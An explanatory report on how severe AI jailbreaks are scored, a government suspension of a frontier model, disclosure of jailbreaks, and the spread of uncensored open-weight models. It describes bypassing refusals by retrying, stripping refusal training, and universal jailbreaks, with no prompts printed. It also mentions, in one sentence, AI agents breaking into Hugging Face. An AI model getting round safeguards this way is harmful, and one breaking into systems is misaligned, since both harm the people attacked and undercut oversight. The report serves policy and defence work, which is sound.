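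Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Adding scores fits this design if each point multiplies the expected harm. Suppose every point triples it. A jailbreak scoring 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes would then be as serious as one scoring 1 on all four, since both would multiply the harm by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. But the first could help a few patient experts do something terrible, while the second gives many people a little help with several minor attacks. Assessors may need to use their power to raise the level in cases like the first.

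The scale shows where the two sides disagreed about the Amazon report. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was 0 and the finding was CJS-0, even though the key phrase was three words long and soon appeared in Fortune (2026). If, as officials said, the technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities, the gain and breadth would both have been high. Testing other models on the same code could have quickly settled much of the disagreement. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already checked the report's findings against GPT-5.5.

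### How Log4Shell changes its score

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a component that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in early December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been very high, because the attacker could have broken into a large part of the world's software through a flaw nobody was defending against. If the technique worked on this flaw alone, it would score 0 for breadth, and the total might look too low. An assessor should then raise the level, since Anthropic lists a novel critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

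If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it.

The weeks in between are harder to judge. A few days after Log4Shell became public, attackers could find instructions online, while many organisations had yet to repair their servers. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw would have scored close to 0 for capability gain because it added little, even though attacks using the flaw were doing serious damage. The scale is useful for deciding what to do about the model, but deciding how urgently to repair servers requires a different measure.

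### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain depends on the baseline, which is what the assessor counts as already available. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, describes the tradeoff between fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others release similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids this but may allow "risk creep", in which each release adds only a small risk over the previous one while the total keeps growing.

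The CJS scale scores a jailbreak against what today's tools can already do, so its baseline moves as new models are released. Suppose one company releases a poorly guarded model that can find a new type of flaw. A jailbreak that gets a rival's model to do the same would now score 0, and the rival would have less reason to fix it. A company can also shift the baseline with its own releases, since five of the models Anthropic used in its exploit comparison were its own. Assessors could reduce this problem by giving each jailbreak two scores, one against today's tools and one against the tools of a fixed date. The gap between the scores would show how much risk had built up since that date.

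It also matters whether the comparison models need a jailbreak. Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws in the Amazon report without one, which makes them a fair baseline. If a rival's model could find them only after weeks of expert work, an attacker would still gain a lot from a three-word request to Fable.

### Who gives the score

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have reason to understate severity, because admitting to a serious jailbreak damages a company's reputation. The paper proposes letting researchers appeal a grade to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

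The rule that assessors can only raise a CJS level protects against pressure to downgrade a finding later. It does not help if the first score is too low. A developer that rates the capability gain at 0 never has to consider the other axes, so an outside assessor should check that score first.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, though the scores do not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US government recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that includes such factors.

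The CJS scale has a similar gap, since a jailbreak technique might get the same level whatever the model can access. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can write something harmful, while a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers can take harmful actions there. Companies using a model would have to assess its access themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most didn't make their own adjustments to CVSS scores.

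Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to own the scale and suggests OWASP, which is developing AIVSS, a broader system for scoring weaknesses in AI systems. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in the outcome, but it is reasonable to worry about companies controlling the measure of their own failures.

### Other kinds of harm

Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and some of its assumptions do not apply to other harms. It gives the highest capability scores to jailbreaks that help experts. For biological weapons, a jailbreak that lets novices do what only experts could do before might be more dangerous, because there are far more novices. Breadth also matters less when one set of instructions could be enough for a catastrophe. Finally, people's vulnerability to a pathogen cannot be fixed as quickly as a software flaw.

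The scale would probably have failed completely with Grok's edited photographs. Apps for making sexual fakes already existed, so an assessor could have scored the capability gain as 0 and stopped there. The harm came from ease of use and reach, so a scale for that kind of abuse would have to give weight to ease of use, reach and the number of victims, even when the capability is old.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to create similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Anthropic called its version an early draft and asked for criticism. By early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have published a revision, and no other developer appeared to have formally adopted the scale.

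### Five ways to respond

A severity level is useful only if it leads to a suitable response. A developer has roughly five options, from the mildest to the harshest.

| Response | What it involves | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Record attempts and check what users obtain | The jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not easily get elsewhere |
| Patch | Retrain the model or a classifier to block the technique | The harm is real but limited, and the fix will not block too much legitimate work |
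| Restrict | Send risky requests to a weaker model, or accept them only from vetted users | The danger is confined to one field, or a good fix will take time |
| Suspend | Take the model offline while investigating | There is credible evidence of severe harm, and no narrower measure would work quickly enough |
| Recall | Withdraw the model for good | The harm is severe and no foreseeable fix would make the model acceptable |

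These options can overlap. A developer might restrict a model on the first day, patch it within a week and monitor it for months afterwards. Deciding in advance who can order each step at night or on a weekend also helps. Anthropic says it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The time needed for confirmation could therefore matter a great deal.

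On the published evidence, the Amazon technique warranted monitoring, or at most a patch. But officials did not have all this evidence on 12 June. They had a warning from a large company with no obvious motive to exaggerate, calls from at least five others, and a model that could reportedly find flaws most human experts would miss. A pause of a day or two to test weaker models on the same code would have been defensible. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access itself.

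A suspension of nearly three weeks is much harder to justify. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the order also cut off the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos to repair critical software. Attackers could still use other models. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems, which US export controls cannot reach, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

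The order's wording also ruled out milder responses. Anthropic already had a system for routing risky requests to Opus 4.8, and could have routed all security work there while it investigated. But Lutnick had restricted access by nationality, not by task, so this would not have satisfied the order. Later that month, the government responded more mildly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI delayed the full launch and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners.

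The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown said it was novel for the department to treat an AI model as a controlled item and remote access to one as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department's export bureau had said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

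Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that suspending models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers perfect resistance an unattainable standard. According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, has proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof does not imply that all models are equally easy to break. A rule for suspending models therefore needs a severity threshold, because a rule triggered by any jailbreak would suspend every model on the market.

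### Publishing or withholding a method

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, whose claim to have "liberated" Fable 5 had caused a stir in June, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. If the claim was true, withholding the method kept it from people who could not have found it themselves, some of whom are dangerous. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to use chatbots to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

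Withholding the details of a jailbreak also causes problems. Nobody else can check a secret jailbreak, so the finder can gain a reputation without proving anything. Other skilled people also learn from the announcement that there may be something to find. If the finder does not tell the developer either, anyone who discovers the weakness independently can still use it.

It is usually best to report a serious jailbreak privately, give the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publish a general account. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, and the deadline stops a company from hiding the problem. A minor jailbreak, such as one that makes a chatbot swear, does not need such care. When in doubt, the finder should treat a jailbreak as serious, because a method that is held back can still be published later, while publication cannot be undone.

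Jailbreaks need somewhat more caution than ordinary software flaws, even after a fix, because a reworded prompt may still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or the deadline has passed.

Private reports can go unanswered, as Shen and colleagues had found. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google directed people to feedback buttons in its products, which give them no way to describe a method.

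The existing routes also come with conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants need the company's consent to reveal even a jailbreak it has fixed, and it is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. However, it does not pay, so a researcher with a valuable method may be tempted to sell it elsewhere.

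Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse, much like the shared centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It would also grade reports, alert government bodies and set a deadline for publication. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Such a body could have checked Pliny's claim without publishing the method. It could also have tested the Amazon technique on several companies' models and given officials and Anthropic the same result. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though developers do not have to act on the reports.

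## When the weights are public

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, retrain its classifiers and close accounts because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then has no account to ban, no log to read and no way to make users install a repair, and it cannot recall the model. These options are gone for good, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

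The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. It can also set licence terms and publish a safer version later, but people can ignore the licence and keep using the old version. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers, but someone it bans can move to another host or run a private copy.

Running a private copy of the largest models takes far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. But in August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the performance of a frontier model (*Open-weight models*).

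### Models that do not refuse

Refusal training changes a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. The altered model keeps much of its underlying ability. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, says that uncensored copies of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release.

Some open-weight models need little or no altering before they will help with harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The number of uncensored copies therefore understates how many models will help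 with a harmful request.

Developers cannot see what people do with these models on their own computers, so researchers count what people publish. Most of it is on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

### The September 2026 count

10a Labs, one of the firms that had tested Fable 5's safeguards, searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that each hold a model or dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them.

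10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) links 12,360 of the repositories to the removal of safeguards:

- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that a model fits on an ordinary computer
- 547 merges of uncensored models with other models
- 178 malicious datasets

Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. If one in ten of the 12,360 were wrongly included, the total would be more than 1,200 too high. The search also missed private repositories and other hosting sites.

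10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before a tool released in late 2025 automated most of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. 10a Labs did not measure how soon after a base model's release the first uncensored copy appeared, so its data cannot confirm Russinovich's "within days".

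The firm also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to uncensored models. Of these, 37 per cent were general chatbots, 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools and another 16 per cent processed documents. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

This growth began months before the automated tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people install a model with one command. Thirty per cent of the applications run on one family of uncensored models that Ollama offers. Ease of installation therefore seems to matter more to people building applications than the number of models available.

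10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also the much broader category of content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, in total, or seven each on average, so most had probably attracted little attention.

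### Why deleting a model does not remove it

On average, other people had repackaged each original model 2.4 times. The copies are under different accounts, in different file formats and on different websites, so deleting the original does not remove them. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies. A commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored model, and hobbyists repackaged it 73 times.

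Original models come from many people, 61 per cent of whom had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and has automated much of the work. Hugging Face could therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few copiers than against hundreds of producers.

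It is less clear how long the reduction would last. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and the firm says copies of that account's 936 models persist elsewhere. A new account could also take over the work, and no website can delete files that people have already downloaded.

### An earlier count with a different meaning

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had reported 11,598 uncensored models a year earlier. Many models come with incomplete descriptions, so the researchers linked each model to the models and datasets it was built from, labelled some of these by hand, and trained a program to infer the remaining labels. For example, a model built from an uncensored model and trained on toxic text is probably uncensored too.

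The researchers often compare their total with the more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, but they started from only the 17,104 that searches had suggested were relevant. They tested 84 of the models their program had classified as uncensored and confirmed that all of them were. The uncensored models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, while a comparison group of 22 ordinary models answered 23 per cent.

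According to Lin and colleagues, the monthly number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs found an average of 89 a month for a period that includes March 2025. The counts differ mainly because Lin and colleagues included compressed copies and any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. 10a Labs counted only originals whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

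Two other counts also differ. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised that they had no safeguards.

| Count | Period covered | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies and merges | 11,598 |
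| Sokhansanj | Up to 2025 | Repositories of models with altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to deliberate removal, including copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as uncensored | Over 6,500 |

The totals can't be compared across studies because the studies differ in what they counted and when. Comparing the first and third totals would wrongly suggest that the supply had barely grown in a year, and comparing 11,598 with 10a Labs' 3,471 originals would wrongly suggest that it had collapsed. The increases within each study are better evidence, and both show rapid growth, though they may reflect the growth of Hugging Face as a whole.

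### Downloads and criminal use

Lin and colleagues also report that 25 of their models had more than a million downloads each. One of them, Mistral-7B, had nearly 20 million. It is an ordinary model from an established French company and had no refusals to remove. The ten most downloaded models account for almost half of all downloads in the study, and most of them are similarly ordinary. Only 8 per cent of the 11,598 models passed 10,000 downloads.

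Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. A company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, and a hobbyist may try 50 models in a weekend, but one download can run a website with thousands of users. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* measured use differently, by scanning the internet for computers running open-weight models. It found 175,000 over 293 days, but about 23,000 of them produced most of the activity. The scan could find only machines that their owners had left reachable from the internet, and it did not establish who was using them or why.

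There is limited evidence of criminal use. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, another 229 on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members were helping newcomers build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell one another. WormGPT, one of the best known of those chatbots, reportedly ran on an early open-weight model.

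The researchers count erotic role play and storytelling as cybercrime, along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role play involved children, but much of the rest may be lawful fiction for adults. The study also covers what people offered and provides little evidence of how many victims there were. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is a clearer case of harm.

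### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, with a score level with Claude Fable 5.1's. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

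Such figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. An average varies less, and Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The companies may also have had private models that reached the same scores earlier.

Open-weight models have been further behind in cybersecurity. In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In July AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government test, also in July, while top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

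Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better. On 8 December AISI reported that the model performed about as well as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kimi refused no requests, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

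The simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one, though two newer OpenAI models had. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), closed models have broadly kept their lead over open-weight models. Both have become much better at hacking.

### What the lag means for closed models

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and from 4 November anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore kept this level of hacking ability from the public for just under five months. In June, Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to twelve months to catch up.

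*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models are making the dispute over access to Mythos irrelevant, and that organisations should prepare for attackers who have similar tools. The advice is sound, but "moot" goes too far. Each month before attackers have comparable models gives Anthropic's partners more time to repair flaws they have found with Mythos. Restrictions on newer models, such as Mythos 5.2, also still limit access to abilities that no open-weight model has matched.

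Restrictions on a model become less useful as open-weight models catch up. In June, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's hacking capabilities would have helped an attacker a lot. By December, the same attacker could get much of that help from Kimi without a jailbreak, so Anthropic has less reason to block legitimate security work at that level of capability.

Five months may also be too short for defenders. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users receive the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix that takes weeks to reach people's computers is therefore not enough, and many organisations install updates far more slowly than browsers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027.

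### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let researchers study how a model works internally, which some safety research requires. They also let others repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a developer can replace a closed one within weeks.

Open-weight models give many organisations a practical privacy advantage. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, so retention rules like Anthropic's would not affect it.

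Independence matters most to users outside the United States. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline could not switch off a copy of Kimi running in Frankfurt. An open-weight model can also be much cheaper. On AISI's simulated networks, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

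Public weights also help defenders. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The US government was considering restrictions on open-weight models at the time. One incident cannot show that a closed model would have done worse, but defenders in an emergency have good reason to want a model that will not refuse to examine malicious code.

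Companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it further. Dean Ball warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape". He had moved from advising the White House to OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models.

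### The case for holding some back

The best reason to withhold a model's weights is that publication is irreversible. A developer can wait six months and still publish, but it can do almost nothing if it discovers after publication that its model can help design a pathogen. This argument does not apply to every model. Most of the benefits to hospitals, researchers and small companies come from far less dangerous models, so a developer could publish those and withhold the few that pose this kind of risk.

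Supporters of open weights reply that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. This is often true of models with hacking ability, as Kimi shows. But if every developer reasons this way, the result is risk creep. The argument also fails for the first developer to reach a new dangerous ability, because nobody else has published a comparable model.

A national ban on publishing weights would have limited effect while developers in other countries continued to publish them. In the second quarter of 2025, 55 per cent of the new repositories in 10a Labs' data were built on Chinese base models, up from 1 per cent at the start of 2024, and the share has since stayed close to half. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing, attackers would still have the stronger model, while American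 researchers and businesses would depend more on Chinese models.

### Protections for open-weight models

Removing dangerous material from the training text looks the most promising for biology. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly than changes made after training. Removing the material cannot help with models that already exist, and someone who has it could add it later. The method also works poorly for hacking, because the relevant material overlaps too much with ordinary programming.

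Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models or make them harder to alter after training. Bengio and colleagues write that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can restore the removed knowledge, and they call the protections for open-weight models immature.

Russinovich instead assumed that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. He trained models to behave normally until the refusals are removed, and then to give fluent answers about chemical and biological weapons that contain a critical error. Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. Between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers had such an error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for altered models without the defence.

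An attacker who compared many answers to the same question could still reconstruct a usable procedure for 8 per cent of the test requests on one model and 63 per cent on another. The defence also fails if an unprotected version of the model is public, and it does nothing against ordinary jailbreaks. Errors could also endanger people nearby. The defence would probably work less well against hacking, because an attacker can test code by running it, while testing a false recipe for a weapon takes time and materials.

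Websites that host models can make uncensored ones harder to find. These models and the tools for making them are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are run by companies that can set and enforce rules. After a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said such software was available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU (2026) pointed out that these sites are not black markets.

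So far Hugging Face has mostly acted on users' reports. Lin and colleagues found that the platform had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models they identified. Stokel-Walker reported that by November 2026 it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. Stricter enforcement would mainly stop casual users, since a third of the models in Lin and colleagues' study had already spread to other platforms. It would also affect security testers and novelists who use uncensored models lawfully. Hugging Face could start with models that their makers advertise for crime, and with the few accounts that copy the most models.

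A developer can also offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published a first assessment of the model's hacking skills (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot opened the API on 23 October and set a deadline for releasing the weights 12 days later, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

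A twelve-day delay before releasing the weights is too short. AISI published its finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on 8 December, more than a month after the weights came out. A delay of several months would give testers time to finish and defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can exploit. The developer could also watch how people use the model in the meantime. For the test results to affect the release, the developer would have to decide beforehand which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

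## Estimating how much a release adds to misuse

Holding a model back for months is justified only if releasing it would have led to more misuse. A jump in reported cases after a launch does not establish this, because attackers may have switched from another tool, or investigators may have started looking harder.

### Attempts, successes and reports

The number of people who succeed in misusing a model depends on three quantities:

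successful misusers = users × share who try × share of those who succeed

OpenAI's weekly users grew from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, though the second figure probably covers more products. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries to misuse the model each week and 3 per cent of those succeed. With 800 million users, 80,000 people try and 2,400 succeed, and with 1.2 billion, 120,000 try and 3,600 succeed. To keep successes at 2,400, OpenAI would have to cut the success rate by a third, to 2 per cent. A developer with a growing user base can therefore improve its safeguards every year and still have more successful misuse.

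Outsiders learn only of the cases that somebody detects and reports:

reported cases = actual cases × share detected

If OpenAI detected 10 per cent of the 2,400 cases, it would report 240. Suppose better safeguards then cut the true number to 1,800, while better monitoring doubled the share detected to 20 per cent. OpenAI would report 360 cases, an increase of half, although misuse had fallen by a quarter.

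Even an accurate count of successes would overstate what a release added, because some people would have succeeded with another chatbot, ordinary hacking software or a hired criminal. If 80 per cent of the 3,600 would have succeeded anyway, the release accounts for only 720 of them. This share is the hardest to measure because it depends on what people would have done without the release. The formulas also count people rather than attacks, so they leave out the large increase in harm when a model lets someone who is already a criminal attack a hundred companies instead of two.

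### Why blocked sessions do not measure misuse

The share of sessions that trigger a classifier can be much higher than the misuse rate, because classifiers also interrupt innocent sessions. For Fable 5, the share that triggered a classifier was under 5 per cent. For example, if 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious, and the classifier stops 900 of these and also interrupts 4.9 per cent of the innocent ones, it will trigger in about 50,000 sessions, or 5 per cent. Fewer than one in 50 of the interrupted sessions would be malicious, and the misuse rate would be 0.1 per cent.

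The trigger rate can also fall while misuse rises, for instance when users find a jailbreak that the classifier misses. The rate changes when the developer's rules change, too. Cybersecurity interventions fell by roughly 60 per cent for some users with Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show that those users attempted less misuse.

For a better estimate, a developer could have people judge random samples of both blocked and unblocked sessions, then use the results to estimate the total number of malicious sessions. The sample of unblocked sessions would have to be huge, because in the example only about one in 10,000 is malicious. Reviewers would also miss some of the malicious sessions.

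### Comparing before and after

A count of misuse before and after a release date is much more informative with a comparison group, which lives through the same weeks without the new model:

effect = change in the group with the model − change in the group without it

Suppose a developer gives a new model to a random half of its accounts for a month. Before the trial, the developer catches 200 accounts a week attempting fraud in each half. During the trial, it catches 300 a week in the half with the new model and 250 in the other. The weekly count rises by 100 in the half with the new model, but it also rises by 50 in the half without it, so the estimated effect of the new model is 50 accounts a week.

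The subtraction assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes this likely. A researcher who instead compares countries that got a model early with countries that got it late should check that misuse followed parallel trends in both groups for some months before the early release. The researcher should also sort cases by the attacker's country, because someone with early access in one country can steal from a bank in another.

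Such a trial works only for common kinds of misuse. With 200 cases a week, chance alone would usually move the count by less than 30, so a rise of 50 is noticeable. A developer that sees three attempts a year to make a biological weapon cannot learn from such a trial whether a release made them more likely.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a natural experiment, since everyone lost the model on the same night and regained it 19 days later. Anthropic could use it to study substitution by checking whether accounts that had been probing Fable gave up or carried on with Opus 4.8, though it could not check whether they moved to another company. The suspension cannot show much about the harm Fable caused, because attackers had only had the model for three days and could still use others.

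In practice, several things spoil these comparisons:

- **Other releases.** Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's API opened on 23 October, its weights followed on 4 November, and Fable 5.2 arrived five days later. If misuse can take anything from a week to three months to appear, a rise in late November could have come from any of them.
- **Press attention.** News coverage encourages more people to try a model and more victims to report. It also invites false connections. The FBI warned about an AI hacking tool called Artex in the same week as a run of outages at Microsoft, US banks and the aviation regulator, but officials had not linked any of them to the tool, as Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?*
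- **Better detection.** The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) tells defenders that Artex may leave its own name in file names and web requests. Anyone who searches old records for the word may find attacks that they had not previously connected with AI.
- **Users moving between models.** If 1,000 fraudsters switch to a new model, its misuse count goes from zero to 1,000 without any additional fraud.
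- **Changes in safeguards.** Anthropic changed both the model and its cybersecurity rules with Fable 5.1, so a comparison around that date would measure the two together.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

All of these problems affect the evidence from autumn 2026. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be right if the rise began late in the month or took time to become visible. Martin's article on the announcement, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), gives no number of attacks, so readers cannot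 tell how large the rise was.

Japan has monthly figures on leaks of personal data. Companies must report a leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The commission's table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), counts reports of leaks that involved unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
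|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the spring rate. Three times as many attacks and three times as many reports per attack would be enough to produce this increase.

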